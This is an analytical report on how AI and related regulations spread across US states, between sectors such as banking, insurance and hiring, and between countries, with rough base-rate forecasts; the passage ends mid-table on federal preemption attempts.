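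Party control explains the same cases almost as well, since Democrats run both Illinois and California. But Democrats also run Colorado, which dropped its assessments. That favours the explanation based on how many companies have to comply, though one state cannot settle the question. According to Epstein Becker Green, states have also begun to require audits of AI hiring tools, and those rules apply to many employers. If more states pass them, the number of companies will look like a weaker explanation.

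The four groups are not independent. California is a source for three of them and Connecticut appears in three, so a change of policy or leadership in one large state could alter several at once. The laws are also all less than three years old. It took two years for many states to copy Virginia's privacy framework, and the template for AI discrimination laws may not exist yet.

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a state passes a law, then the chance that the law contains a particular duty, and multiply the two. Of the three states with a full frontier model law, only Illinois requires audits. With so few cases, a common adjustment is to add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, which gives two out of five, or 40 percent. If a state has a 5 percent chance of passing a frontier law next year, its chance of passing one with audits is about 2 percent. Illinois's law is the most recent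 of the three, so a forecaster who thinks later states will copy the latest version could use a higher figure than 40 percent.

Warnings that the user is talking to AI are close to standard in chatbot laws, so 90 percent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next law will require one. Only California requires yearly safety audits for chatbots, and 10 percent would be a high estimate of the chance that a new law in a state with a small legislature will include them.

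## Do rules move from one sector to another?

Some of the duties in AI laws began as rules for other purposes. In 2011 US bank supervisors told banks to list, test and independently review their statistical models, and in 2023 the insurance commissioners' AI bulletin asked insurers for much the same. New York City's law on hiring software uses a calculation from federal employment guidelines of 1978. Colorado's 2024 AI Act cited a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The lags range from under a year to more than forty years.

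| Original | Later text | Date | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance on models, April 2011 | Insurance commissioners' AI bulletin | December 2023 | 12.7 |
| | New York State letter to insurers | July 2024 | 13.3 |
| | Canadian guideline that covers insurers | 2025 | about 14 |
| Four-fifths test, 1978 | New York City law on hiring software | December 2021 | 43 |
| | New York State letter to insurers | July 2024 | 46 |
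| NIST AI framework, January 2023 | Insurance commissioners' AI bulletin | December 2023 | 0.9 |
| | Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | 1.3 |
| | Texas AI law | June 2025 | 2.4 |

### Bank guidance on models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7. It defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates, such as a credit score. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people look for a model's flaws and can get it changed. They need an incentive to object, technical skill, and enough standing for managers to listen.

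*Navigating Risk* (2017), an article in *The Actuary*, the magazine of a US actuaries' society, adds that SR 11-7 called for an inventory of models and for validation with some independence from the developers. The OCC had recommended independent review in 2000, so SR 11-7 itself expanded an older text.

Other bank supervisors took years to follow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third US bank supervisor, adopted the text in June 2017 with only technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Canada had a guideline for deposit-taking institutions that year. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) in May 2023. Unlike SR 11-7, the principles also cover models with qualitative output, such as software that recommends products to customers. The authority had proposed applying them to all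 banks, but after consultation it limited them to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate required capital.

Insurance professionals issued guidance on models before insurance regulators did. In 2012 a council of North American insurers' chief risk officers published principles for validating models, including independence. The Actuary reports that actuarial guidance had incorporated parts of the banking rules by 2017. Besides the model inventory, the NAIC's 2023 bulletin asked insurers to validate and retest their models and to consider the independence of decision-makers at each stage.

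Similar duties in banking and insurance are weak evidence of copying, because insurers had other sources for them. The European Union's Solvency II rules, for example, have required validation of insurers' internal models since 2016. A shared phrase is better evidence. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* reports that New York's 2024 letter on insurers' use of AI asks for "effective challenge". That term comes from bank supervisors.

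On 17 April 2026 the three US supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and validation but describes model inventories only as "common industry practice". It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices.

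The OCC (2026) soon covered the excluded systems in a framework for its examiners, which suggests that controls should become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework includes testing, documentation and independent challenge among its sixteen components, so it brings the 2011 ideas back for newer AI as advice to examiners.

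Replacing SR 11-7 did not change the texts that resemble it. The insurance bulletin and New York's letter remain in place, and British supervisors extended their principles while the Americans were cutting back. From 16 April 2026, the day before the US replacement, the Prudential Regulation Authority expected banks with approved internal models to apply its 2023 principles to their stress-test models too (*Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026*, 2026). A forecast about insurers' duties should be based on what insurance regulators do, even if the duties came from banking.

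### The four-fifths test

The four-fifths test compares how often an employer selects people from different groups. Suppose a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a sign of possible disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that harms one group much more than others. Federal agencies included the test in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

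New York City's council took up a bill on hiring software in February 2020 and enacted it as Local Law 144 in December 2021 (AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*). The city published its final rules in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if they have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (Lowenstein Sandler's *Navigating New York City's Law on Use of AI in Hiring*, 2023). The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category and for combinations of them (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*). A tool with a ratio of 0.6 can still satisfy Local Law 144 because the law requires an audit but no particular result. The city copied the calculation and left liability to existing discrimination law.

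Few employers have visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Some of the others may have been exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

A state audit in December 2025 found that New York City was missing violations of its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department has promised to adopt most of their recommendations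 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

No state appears to have enacted New York City's full combination of a yearly outside audit, published impact ratios and notice to candidates. Illinois bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment and requires notice, but not an audit. California's employment regulations treat bias testing as evidence that can help an employer defend itself. The nearest thing to evidence of copying is Epstein Becker Green's report that states began to require audits of hiring tools in 2026, more than four years after the city acted. A forecasting question has to specify who performs the audit and whether the employer must publish the results.

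The federal source of the test is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law against employers, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027 (National Law Review). Other agencies could keep using them. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers will remain liable for disparate impact even without the guidelines. Rescission would not repeal Local Law 144, which is a separate city law.

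Insurance regulators have taken up this kind of testing more cautiously. New York State's draft letter of January 2024 required insurers to test underwriting and pricing for disproportionate adverse effects, which went beyond both the NAIC bulletin and Colorado's rules, according to Willkie's *AI in Insurance Update* (2024). The final letter, issued on 11 July (Katten's *NYDFS Releases Circular Letter on the Use of AI and Data*), lists the same ratio among several measures an insurer may use.

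The test fits insurance badly because insurance law allows prices to differ when expected losses differ, so lawful prices can still produce a low ratio. NAMIC, a trade group of insurers, made a related argument against an NAIC draft paper on predictive models in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*. It objected that a disparate impact standard had no basis in the governing law and that regulators could not create one in a white paper.

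In lending, analysts commonly calculate the ratio from loan approvals, but this is a professional practice that has spread without an adoption event a forecaster could date.

### The NIST framework as a legal standard

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organizations in any sector to use voluntarily. It has legal force only where another document gives it that force. The NAIC bulletin lets an insurer rely on it, in whole or in part, for the written AI programme that regulators expect.

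Statutes have gone further. Colorado's 2024 act used the framework to judge whether a company's risk management programme was reasonable. It also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following the framework or a comparable one. The 2026 replacement dropped the duty to run such a programme, so it no longer uses the framework to judge one. It gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, which partly replaces the old defence.

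Texas's 2025 law protects a company that discovers a violation through its own review, if the company substantially complies with the 2024 generative AI supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or with another recognized framework. Montana's 2025 computing law directs operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the NIST framework in a risk policy. Virginia's vetoed bill would also have given weight to the NIST framework. California's frontier model law refers to national and international standards without naming NIST.

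NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, has a longer record of state adoption. In 2018 Ohio became the first state to give companies that followed it a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. Utah and Connecticut passed laws with related protections in 2021, and Iowa did so in 2023. Three followers among 49 states in five years is a hazard rate of a little over 1 percent a year. States have taken up the AI framework faster at first. Texas and Montana, 4 percent of the remaining states, acted in the year after Colorado. Two adoptions are too few to show that the faster pace will last.

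Companies have a reason to ask lawmakers to cite voluntary guidance, because a legal defence is more useful to them than guidance alone. But the citation lasts only as long as the duty it provides a defence against, as Colorado showed when it replaced its AI act.

### How a rule crosses

A supervisor responsible for two sectors can extend a rule from one to the other without a new statute. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) oversees both banks and insurers. Its 2017 guideline covered only deposit-taking institutions, but the version it completed in 2025 will also apply to insurers from 1 May 2027 (Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*). The new version covers both AI and traditional actuarial models (OSFI's *Backgrounder*). The New York department that used "effective challenge" in its insurance letter also supervises banks.

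A rule does not always move between sectors that share a supervisor. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises both banks and insurers in Britain, but its guidance on model risk excludes insurers and credit unions. Canada's November 2023 draft of Guideline E-23 covered federally regulated private pension plans, but the final version left them out (Torys, *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23*, 2025).

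Consultants, auditors and actuaries can bring a practice from one sector to another much sooner, as the insurers' principles of 2012 suggest. According to a footnote in the British guidance, vendors and external consultants may find it useful (Prudential Regulation Authority). A consultant who has built a model inventory for a bank can sell the same service to an insurer before any insurance regulator requires one. By the time a regulator does, larger insurers may already comply, so the rule meets less opposition.

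Companies active in two sectors may carry rules from one to the other through their internal policies. For example, a financial group that owns a bank and an insurer has reason to use one model policy for both. This route is the hardest to measure because a company can change its policy without telling anyone.

### Forecasting without a base rate

Calculating a base rate for movement between sectors would require a list of rules that could have moved, including those that never did, and nobody keeps one. Compiling it would be hard, because the number of sectors depends on how one divides the economy, and regulators rewrite a rule so heavily for a new sector that the date of adoption is debatable. Even these three cases differ. Local Law 144 stayed within employment, while NIST wrote its framework for every sector, so the framework had no sector boundary to cross.

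All three originals reached US insurance regulation, after 12.7, 46 and 0.9 years. Three crossings in about 60 years of combined waiting is a rate of 5 percent a year. That rate is too high as a general estimate because it leaves out the rules that never crossed. It also depends heavily on the four-fifths test, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the waiting time. It is still useful as an upper limit when regulators in the new sector have not yet acted. If no insurance regulator had drafted a version of the OCC's framework for AI agents, the chance of one adopting it within two years would be at most about 10 percent, and 5 percent would be a reasonable guess.

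A published draft is much stronger evidence that a sector will get a rule than a similarity between its problems and another sector's. New York finished its insurance letter six months after the draft, Britain finished its bank principles within about a year, and Canada finished its guideline in under two years. Abandoned drafts attract less notice, so the true completion rate is lower than these three cases suggest, but a forecaster could start at about 70 percent for completion within two years. The chance that the final text will cover everyone in the draft needs a separate, lower estimate, because Britain and Canada both narrowed theirs.

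Once one regulator in the new sector has acted, that sector's own record, such as the NAIC's record with its bulletin and model laws, is a better guide to how the rule will spread there than the rule's history elsewhere.

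## How fast do AI rules spread between countries?

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. By the end of 2025, three countries outside the EU had passed general AI laws that bind companies: South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. That is about two a year. Data protection laws are the usual precedent for how the AI Act might spread. About six new countries a year have adopted them since 2010, compared with only one or two a year before 2000.

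### Data protection laws

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, a law professor in Australia, keeps the standard count of countries with such laws, which reached 172 by March 2025 (Greenleaf 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). Ten countries passed their first law in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s (Greenleaf and Cottier 2020, *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*).

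The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began applying it in 2018. Countries passed their first data privacy laws at only a slightly higher rate after 2016, although commentators often credit the GDPR with the worldwide spread of these laws. From 2010 to 2016, 40 countries passed a first law, or 5.7 a year. From 2017 to 2024, 52 did, or 6.5 a year, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Greenleaf's average is 5.4 a year since 2020, compared with 6.2 in the 2010s and 3.3 since 1973.

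The hazard rate rose more clearly, because fewer countries were left to adopt. The next table uses Greenleaf's assessments of global data privacy laws (Greenleaf, 2017, 2019, 2021, 2025). For example, assuming 200 countries could ever adopt a data privacy law, 11 of the 91 remaining countries did so in 2015–16, which is 12.1 percent in two years, or 6.2 percent a year.

| Period | Countries with a law | New | Yearly hazard rate, 200 potential adopters | Yearly hazard rate, 240 potential adopters |
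|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 109 to 120 | 11 | 6% | 4% |
| 2017–18 | 120 to 132 | 12 | 8% | 5% |
| 2019–20 | 132 to 145 | 13 | 10% | 6% |
| 2021–22 | 145 to 160 | 15 | 15% | 8% |
| 2023–24 | 160 to 172 | 12 | 16% | 8% |

Nobody knows how many potential adopters there are. Greenleaf counts some self-governing territories as well as states, so the total depends on which territories could pass such a law. If the total is 240, the hazard rate stopped rising after 2022. Late in the spread of any rule, the hazard rate depends heavily on how many potential adopters remain, which the forecaster has to guess.

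Greenleaf and Cottier forecast in 2020 that more than 200 countries would have a data protection law by the end of the decade if the pace of the 2010s continued. That pace would have given about 174 by March 2025, which almost exactly matches the actual count. The pace will be harder to sustain because many of the remaining countries have shown no interest for fifty years. In 2023, however, only 18 percent of UN members had neither a law nor a bill, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (2023).

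The GDPR had a larger effect on what the laws contain. Twelve countries passed a first law between the start of 2021 and mid-March 2022, and most of them drew substantially on the GDPR (Greenleaf 2022, *Now 157 Countries*). Countries with older laws also rewrote them, and Greenleaf concluded in 2025 that revisions now matter more than first laws. A forecaster who counts only first adoptions will miss most of the GDPR's influence, including on the US state privacy laws that borrowed its vocabulary.

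Countries outside Europe were copying its data protection rules long before 2016. The EU's 1995 data protection directive went further than two earlier international agreements. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, summarise a 2012 study by Greenleaf that checked 33 laws from outside Europe for ten elements the directive had added. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of the ten, and 28 restricted the export of personal data.

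### The reward for copying

The GDPR's limits on exporting personal data gave other countries a reason to adopt similar rules. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately. Companies sending data anywhere else need additional safeguards. The Commission reviews each decision every four years.

Japan raised its standards and then received an adequacy decision from the EU. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the recognition is mutual, and Japan's law is now the closest to the GDPR among those of the region's main economies. Albania's parliament passed a law in December 2024 that states its alignment with the GDPR. The Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington thinks countries adopted European-style rules partly to keep data flowing and partly because they shared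 Europe's concerns.

The second reason probably matters more. By 2022, about 127 countries outside the EU's single market had data protection laws, but the Commission had approved only 14 jurisdictions. Roughly nine in ten had therefore adopted a law without getting approval, though some may have hoped for it. Siegmann and Anderljung also attribute most of the copying to the appeal of the European model.

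The United States got much of the access to European personal data that the EU offers countries with equivalent privacy rules, without adopting such rules itself. It negotiated special arrangements for data transfers in 2000 and again in 2015–16. The EU's highest court struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, and each time the two sides began negotiating a replacement. A forecaster should therefore expect the EU's conditions on data transfers to be more effective at changing the laws of smaller trading partners.

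The AI Act has no adequacy decisions, so a country that copies it gets no easier access to the European market. Its companies must still meet the Act's requirements for whatever they sell there. Japan and South Korea have strict data protection laws and adequacy decisions, yet both chose much lighter rules for AI.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the world through the size of its market. In its *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running two. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* gives the example of websites that ask visitors worldwide for consent to cookies. Companies that have standardized in this way may lobby against foreign rules that conflict with Europe's. In the *de jure* form, other governments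 pass similar laws.

Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions for the *de facto* form. The EU market must be large, its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and its regulators must be capable. Customers must not leave when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality. Keeping two versions of the product must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere. This last condition often fails for software. In January 2021, for example, WhatsApp introduced a new privacy policy but applied some of its most criticized parts only to users outside Europe.

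*EU AI Act*, from Privacy Laws & Business, distinguishes a third case, the Act's own legal reach. According to Nagrath's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026), the Act binds any provider in the world whose AI reaches users in the EU. When an American company complies for its European customers, it is obeying EU law, and no other country has adopted a rule.

There are signs of a *de facto* Brussels Effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) describes the EU AI Act reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that mentions of the Act in company policies are a poor test of whether it protects anyone. A forecast of laws depends more on whether company compliance leads to legislation. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case in which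 EU rules had spread that way, a standard for environmental management in the 1990s.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They wrote that other governments might copy it because they find the text useful, because the EU promotes it through international bodies, because companies that already comply lobby for it at home, or because the EU offers an incentive, as it does for data. They thought the usefulness of the text would matter most, since the EU was early and other countries faced similar problems, and they doubted that the AI Act would offer much of an incentive.

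| Forecast in 2022 | Their wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries adopt some EU-inspired AI rules | likely | Correct |
| Others require labels for chatbots and deepfakes | likely | Correct, but California acted first |
| Requirements for high-risk systems spread | particularly likely among the Act's parts | Mixed: South Korea kept a light version |
| Liberal democracies copy the bans | "decent chance" | Neither South Korea nor Japan did |
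| The United States adopts an EU-style federal law | unlikely | Correct so far |

The forecast was better on direction than on strength. Nobody can calculate its accuracy because it used words instead of percentages. A reader could take "decent chance" to mean 30 percent or 60 percent, and each reading would give the forecast a different score.

The Brookings analysis, also from 2022, predicted that the proposed EU AI Act would have less influence abroad. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, manufacturers would probably follow EU rules worldwide, but international standards bodies and foreign governments would help write them. For AI in hiring, education or credit, the rules would spread only where the software was part of an international platform such as LinkedIn. A developer that built separate hiring tools for different countries would follow the Act in Europe and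 only the parts that were cheap to follow elsewhere. Chatbot notices would spread to most websites but have little effect.

Later critics focused on governments. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* collects three explanations for why few governments have copied the EU AI Act. First, the Act is hard to copy because it combines product safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text. Second, the EU moved ahead of international negotiations on AI. Third, companies bear the Act's costs before they can sell anything, while Britain and Japan let them release products first and watch for problems. Many governments also see more benefit than risk in AI, whereas almost all agreed that privacy needed protection. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* similarly argues that the Brussels effect theory may overestimate the Act's global impact because of the nature of the AI market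 and the form of the Act.

These explanations fit the record better than the optimistic forecast does, though the critics had the advantage of writing later. CEPA adds that a serious AI accident could lead more countries to adopt EU-style rules, because governments in a hurry would have a finished EU text to copy. The number of US breach notification laws jumped after one scandal, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

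### What countries have done

| Jurisdiction | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan | Passed an act to promote AI in May 2025 | In force, without penalties |
| Kazakhstan | Enacted an AI law in November 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Passed an AI law in December 2025 | In force since March 2026 |
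| Brazil | Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 | No vote in the lower house by the end of 2025 |
| Canada | Government introduced a bill in June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended |
| United Kingdom | Government promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 | No government bill by the end of 2025; existing regulators issue guidance |
| European Union | AI Act in force since August 2024 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

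A bill can look like a sure precedent for years and still fail to become law. CEPA described Canada's AI bill as one of the two closest to the EU model and still before Parliament, when it had already lapsed. The other was Brazil's bill, which sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Industry lobbying weakened some of its provisions on high-risk systems before it reached the lower house.

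The rate of adoption depends on what counts as an AI law. In the 17 months to the end of 2025, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed laws that put enforceable duties on companies. Japan also passed an act, but it mainly organizes government support for AI and asks companies to cooperate. If Japan's act counts, so should the laws El Salvador and Taiwan passed in 2025, which mostly promote AI or set principles for government. Including these laws raises the total from three to six.

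If there are 200 countries and territories in total, about 170 outside the EU's single market could have passed such a law. The next table compares them with data protection, using the same total.

| Kind of law | New countries per year | Yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws that bind companies, August 2024 to December 2025 | 2.1 | 1.2% |
| All general AI laws, August 2024 to December 2025 | 4.2 | 2.5% |
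| Data protection, 1970s and 1980s | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| Data protection, 1990s | 2.0 | 1.2% |
| Data protection, 2000s | 4.0 | 2.8% |
| Data protection, 2017–2024 | 6.5 | 12% |

AI laws are spreading much more slowly than data protection laws do today, but faster than data protection laws did in their first twenty years. The second comparison is fairer because it covers both kinds of law when they were new. Three adoptions in 17 months are very little evidence, though, and the true rate could be anywhere from about one every two years to six a year. A reasonable forecast for 2027 is two new binding laws, with none or five both possible.

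Both AI rates are also well below the 5 percent a year that DellaVigna and Kim estimated for American states. Countries differ from one another more than states do, and they share fewer lobbyists, legislators' associations and news stories.

Several common cases should not count as AI rules spreading between countries. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half only apply the AI Act. EU members have to pass such laws. Norway is also incorporating the Act, but it adopts most single-market law as a member of the European Economic Area. Peru's first AI law dates from 2023, before the Act was final. CEPA considers Peru the clearest imitator, with two laws and seventeen bills that echo the EU's approach, although analysts doubt that Peru's regulators can enforce them.

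Timing alone does not prove copying. South Korea's legislature passed its act five months after the EU published the AI Act, but *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports that the Korean text consolidated 19 bills introduced since May 2024. Some of those bills predate the final EU text, though all came after the Commission's 2021 proposal. A forecaster needs evidence of a link, such as shared terms or officials who name their source.

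### The EU postpones its own rules

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, delaying its central part before it had applied to anyone. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The main reason was missing technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards would have told most companies what to do. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Many member states had also not set up their national authorities in time.

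Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The amendment delays parts of the Act but also adds prohibited practices, which apply from 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

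Sources give different dates for the amendment. European Parliament Research dates its adoption to 29 May, Raposo writes that the Parliament adopted it in June, and European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July. A forecasting question about whether the EU would adopt the delay "by 30 June" could therefore have resolved either way, depending on the source named in it.

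Governments that copy the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will have no results to learn from until 2028 at the earliest. South Korea's act came into force almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties apply, though its government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. If the European rules work well once they apply, copying could speed up around 2029 or 2030, as it did for data protection decades after the first laws. But the delay in applying the rules could instead persuade undecided governments that they are impractical. Past cases give little basis for judging which is more likely.

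### What travelled and what stayed in Europe

The idea of sorting AI by risk has spread furthest. South Korea has one regulated category, "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as health care, hiring and loans. Kazakhstan and Vietnam each use three levels of risk. All three countries also require labels or notices for AI-generated content. The EU may not be the source of this requirement, since California passed a law in 2018 requiring some bots to identify themselves, and China proposed rules for labelling synthetic media in January 2022.

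South Korea and Vietnam also copied the idea of applying their rules to foreign companies. South Korea requires large foreign AI providers to appoint a local representative, and Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to at least name a local contact. Governments have a reason to keep this part, because most leading AI companies are based abroad.

The costlier parts of the EU's rules spread less. The EU requires many high-risk systems to pass a formal assessment before sale, sometimes by an outside body. In South Korea, according to CEPA, developers file a risk review with the ministry and can choose whether to seek outside certification. South Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, or €70 million for a company with €1 billion in sales. South Korea also has no equivalent of the EU's "unacceptable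 risk" category, so it bans no uses outright, and it offers tax breaks and research funds alongside its requirements.

Kazakhstan bans some uses of AI, including manipulative techniques and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and Vietnam requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. The usual summary, that other countries adopt the EU's terms but not its obligations, therefore describes South Korea and Japan better than Kazakhstan and Vietnam. One possible reason is that South Korea and Japan have large AI industries to protect, but with only four countries to compare, this is a guess.

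| Feature | Binding laws outside the EU that have it | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Labels for AI content | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Bans on some uses | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Assessment before use, for high-risk systems | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Fines as high as the EU's | 0 of 3 | 20% |

As before, the estimates add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to each count. The last estimate is probably too high, because if a country with a small market threatened to fine a company 7 percent of its worldwide sales, the company might stop selling its product there.

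### Principles, a treaty and supervisors' papers

Governments also make joint agreements on AI rules, which spread much faster than laws because they require less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries signed up at once. The G20 group of large economies issued a declaration soon after. Siegmann and Anderljung trace many of the OECD's ideas to the EU's expert group on "trustworthy AI", which had published its guidelines in April 2019.

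The principles are non-binding, and signing them has been a weak predictor of legislation. Nineteen of the 42 signatories are now outside the EU, and three of those (Japan, Peru and South Korea) had a general AI law by the end of 2025, a hazard rate of under 3 percent a year. Siegmann and Anderljung noticed in 2022 that Singapore and New Zealand had used EU language in their AI strategies, and wondered whether similar regulation would follow. CEPA later found that both still relied on flexible guidance or existing law.

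South Korea issued ethical guidelines in 2020, and Japan's ministries published guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes both as non-binding. South Korea passed an AI law four years after its guidelines, while Japan's 2025 act leaves its guidelines voluntary.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It obliges states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It fully covers public authorities, but each state can choose how to address the risks from private companies, and national security is exempt. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect after five ratifications. Switzerland, which rejected a general AI law like the EU's, plans to carry out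 the treaty through small changes to existing laws.

A similar treaty on data protection, the Council of Europe's 1981 Convention 108, suggests that a treaty can strongly influence the content of later laws while gaining members slowly. Greenleaf described the growth of international privacy agreements in general as usually a "snail race". Yet Convention 108 shaped the EU's 1995 directive, and by 2018 all 126 national privacy laws that Greenleaf had examined included the convention's ten core elements.

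The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, including the American states. In July 2025 it published a paper on supervising AI that explains how the association's existing core principles, on matters such as governance and the treatment of customers, apply when an insurer uses AI. The paper creates no new standards, and a supervisor that ignores it faces no direct consequence. The core principles carry more weight, because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them when they assess a country's financial regulation.

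The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, followed in August 2025 with an opinion addressed to national supervisors. It covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. For these systems, EIOPA asks for risk management, record-keeping, data quality, human oversight and explanations in proportion to the risk. The opinion interprets existing duties, as do the American insurance commissioners' bulletin and much of the bank supervisors' guidance on models. Both papers appeared more than a year and a half after the American bulletin, so neither could have prompted it.

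A forecast would count national adoptions, such as a supervisor's circular that cites one of these papers. The OECD's record suggests starting with a low yearly rate. A forecaster could reasonably use a rate above the 3 percent for AI laws, because insurance circulars need no legislature, but far below the 37 percent that the American bulletin reached in its first year, because most foreign supervisors have no ready-made template like it.

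## What stops or reverses the spread?

The US Congress can forbid states to copy California's AI laws, whereas no government can forbid a country such as Brazil to copy the EU's AI Act. Supporters of a ban on state laws have tried repeatedly to pass one since July 2025, but Congress had not done so by December 2026. Fewer states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, though there is only weak evidence that federal pressure caused the decline. Vetoes and lawsuits have stopped or delayed individual laws, and Colorado's legislature replaced its own AI law.

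### How preemption works

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can write the override into a statute, or a court can infer it when a state law conflicts with a federal one (implied preemption). A federal statute can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. A moratorium bars states from regulating for some years, even if no federal rule replaces theirs.

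Congress has stopped a digital rule from spreading before. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrode most state laws on unsolicited commercial email, including a strict California law that had not yet taken effect.

| Date | Federal attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Five-year ban | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Proposal to use the defence bill | Preemption | Left out of the bill |
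| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for one light national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year ban on laws about developing AI models | Draft only |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats laws like Colorado's as impliedly preempted | Still a proposal |
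| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new duties on AI developers in three areas | Not passed; under revision |

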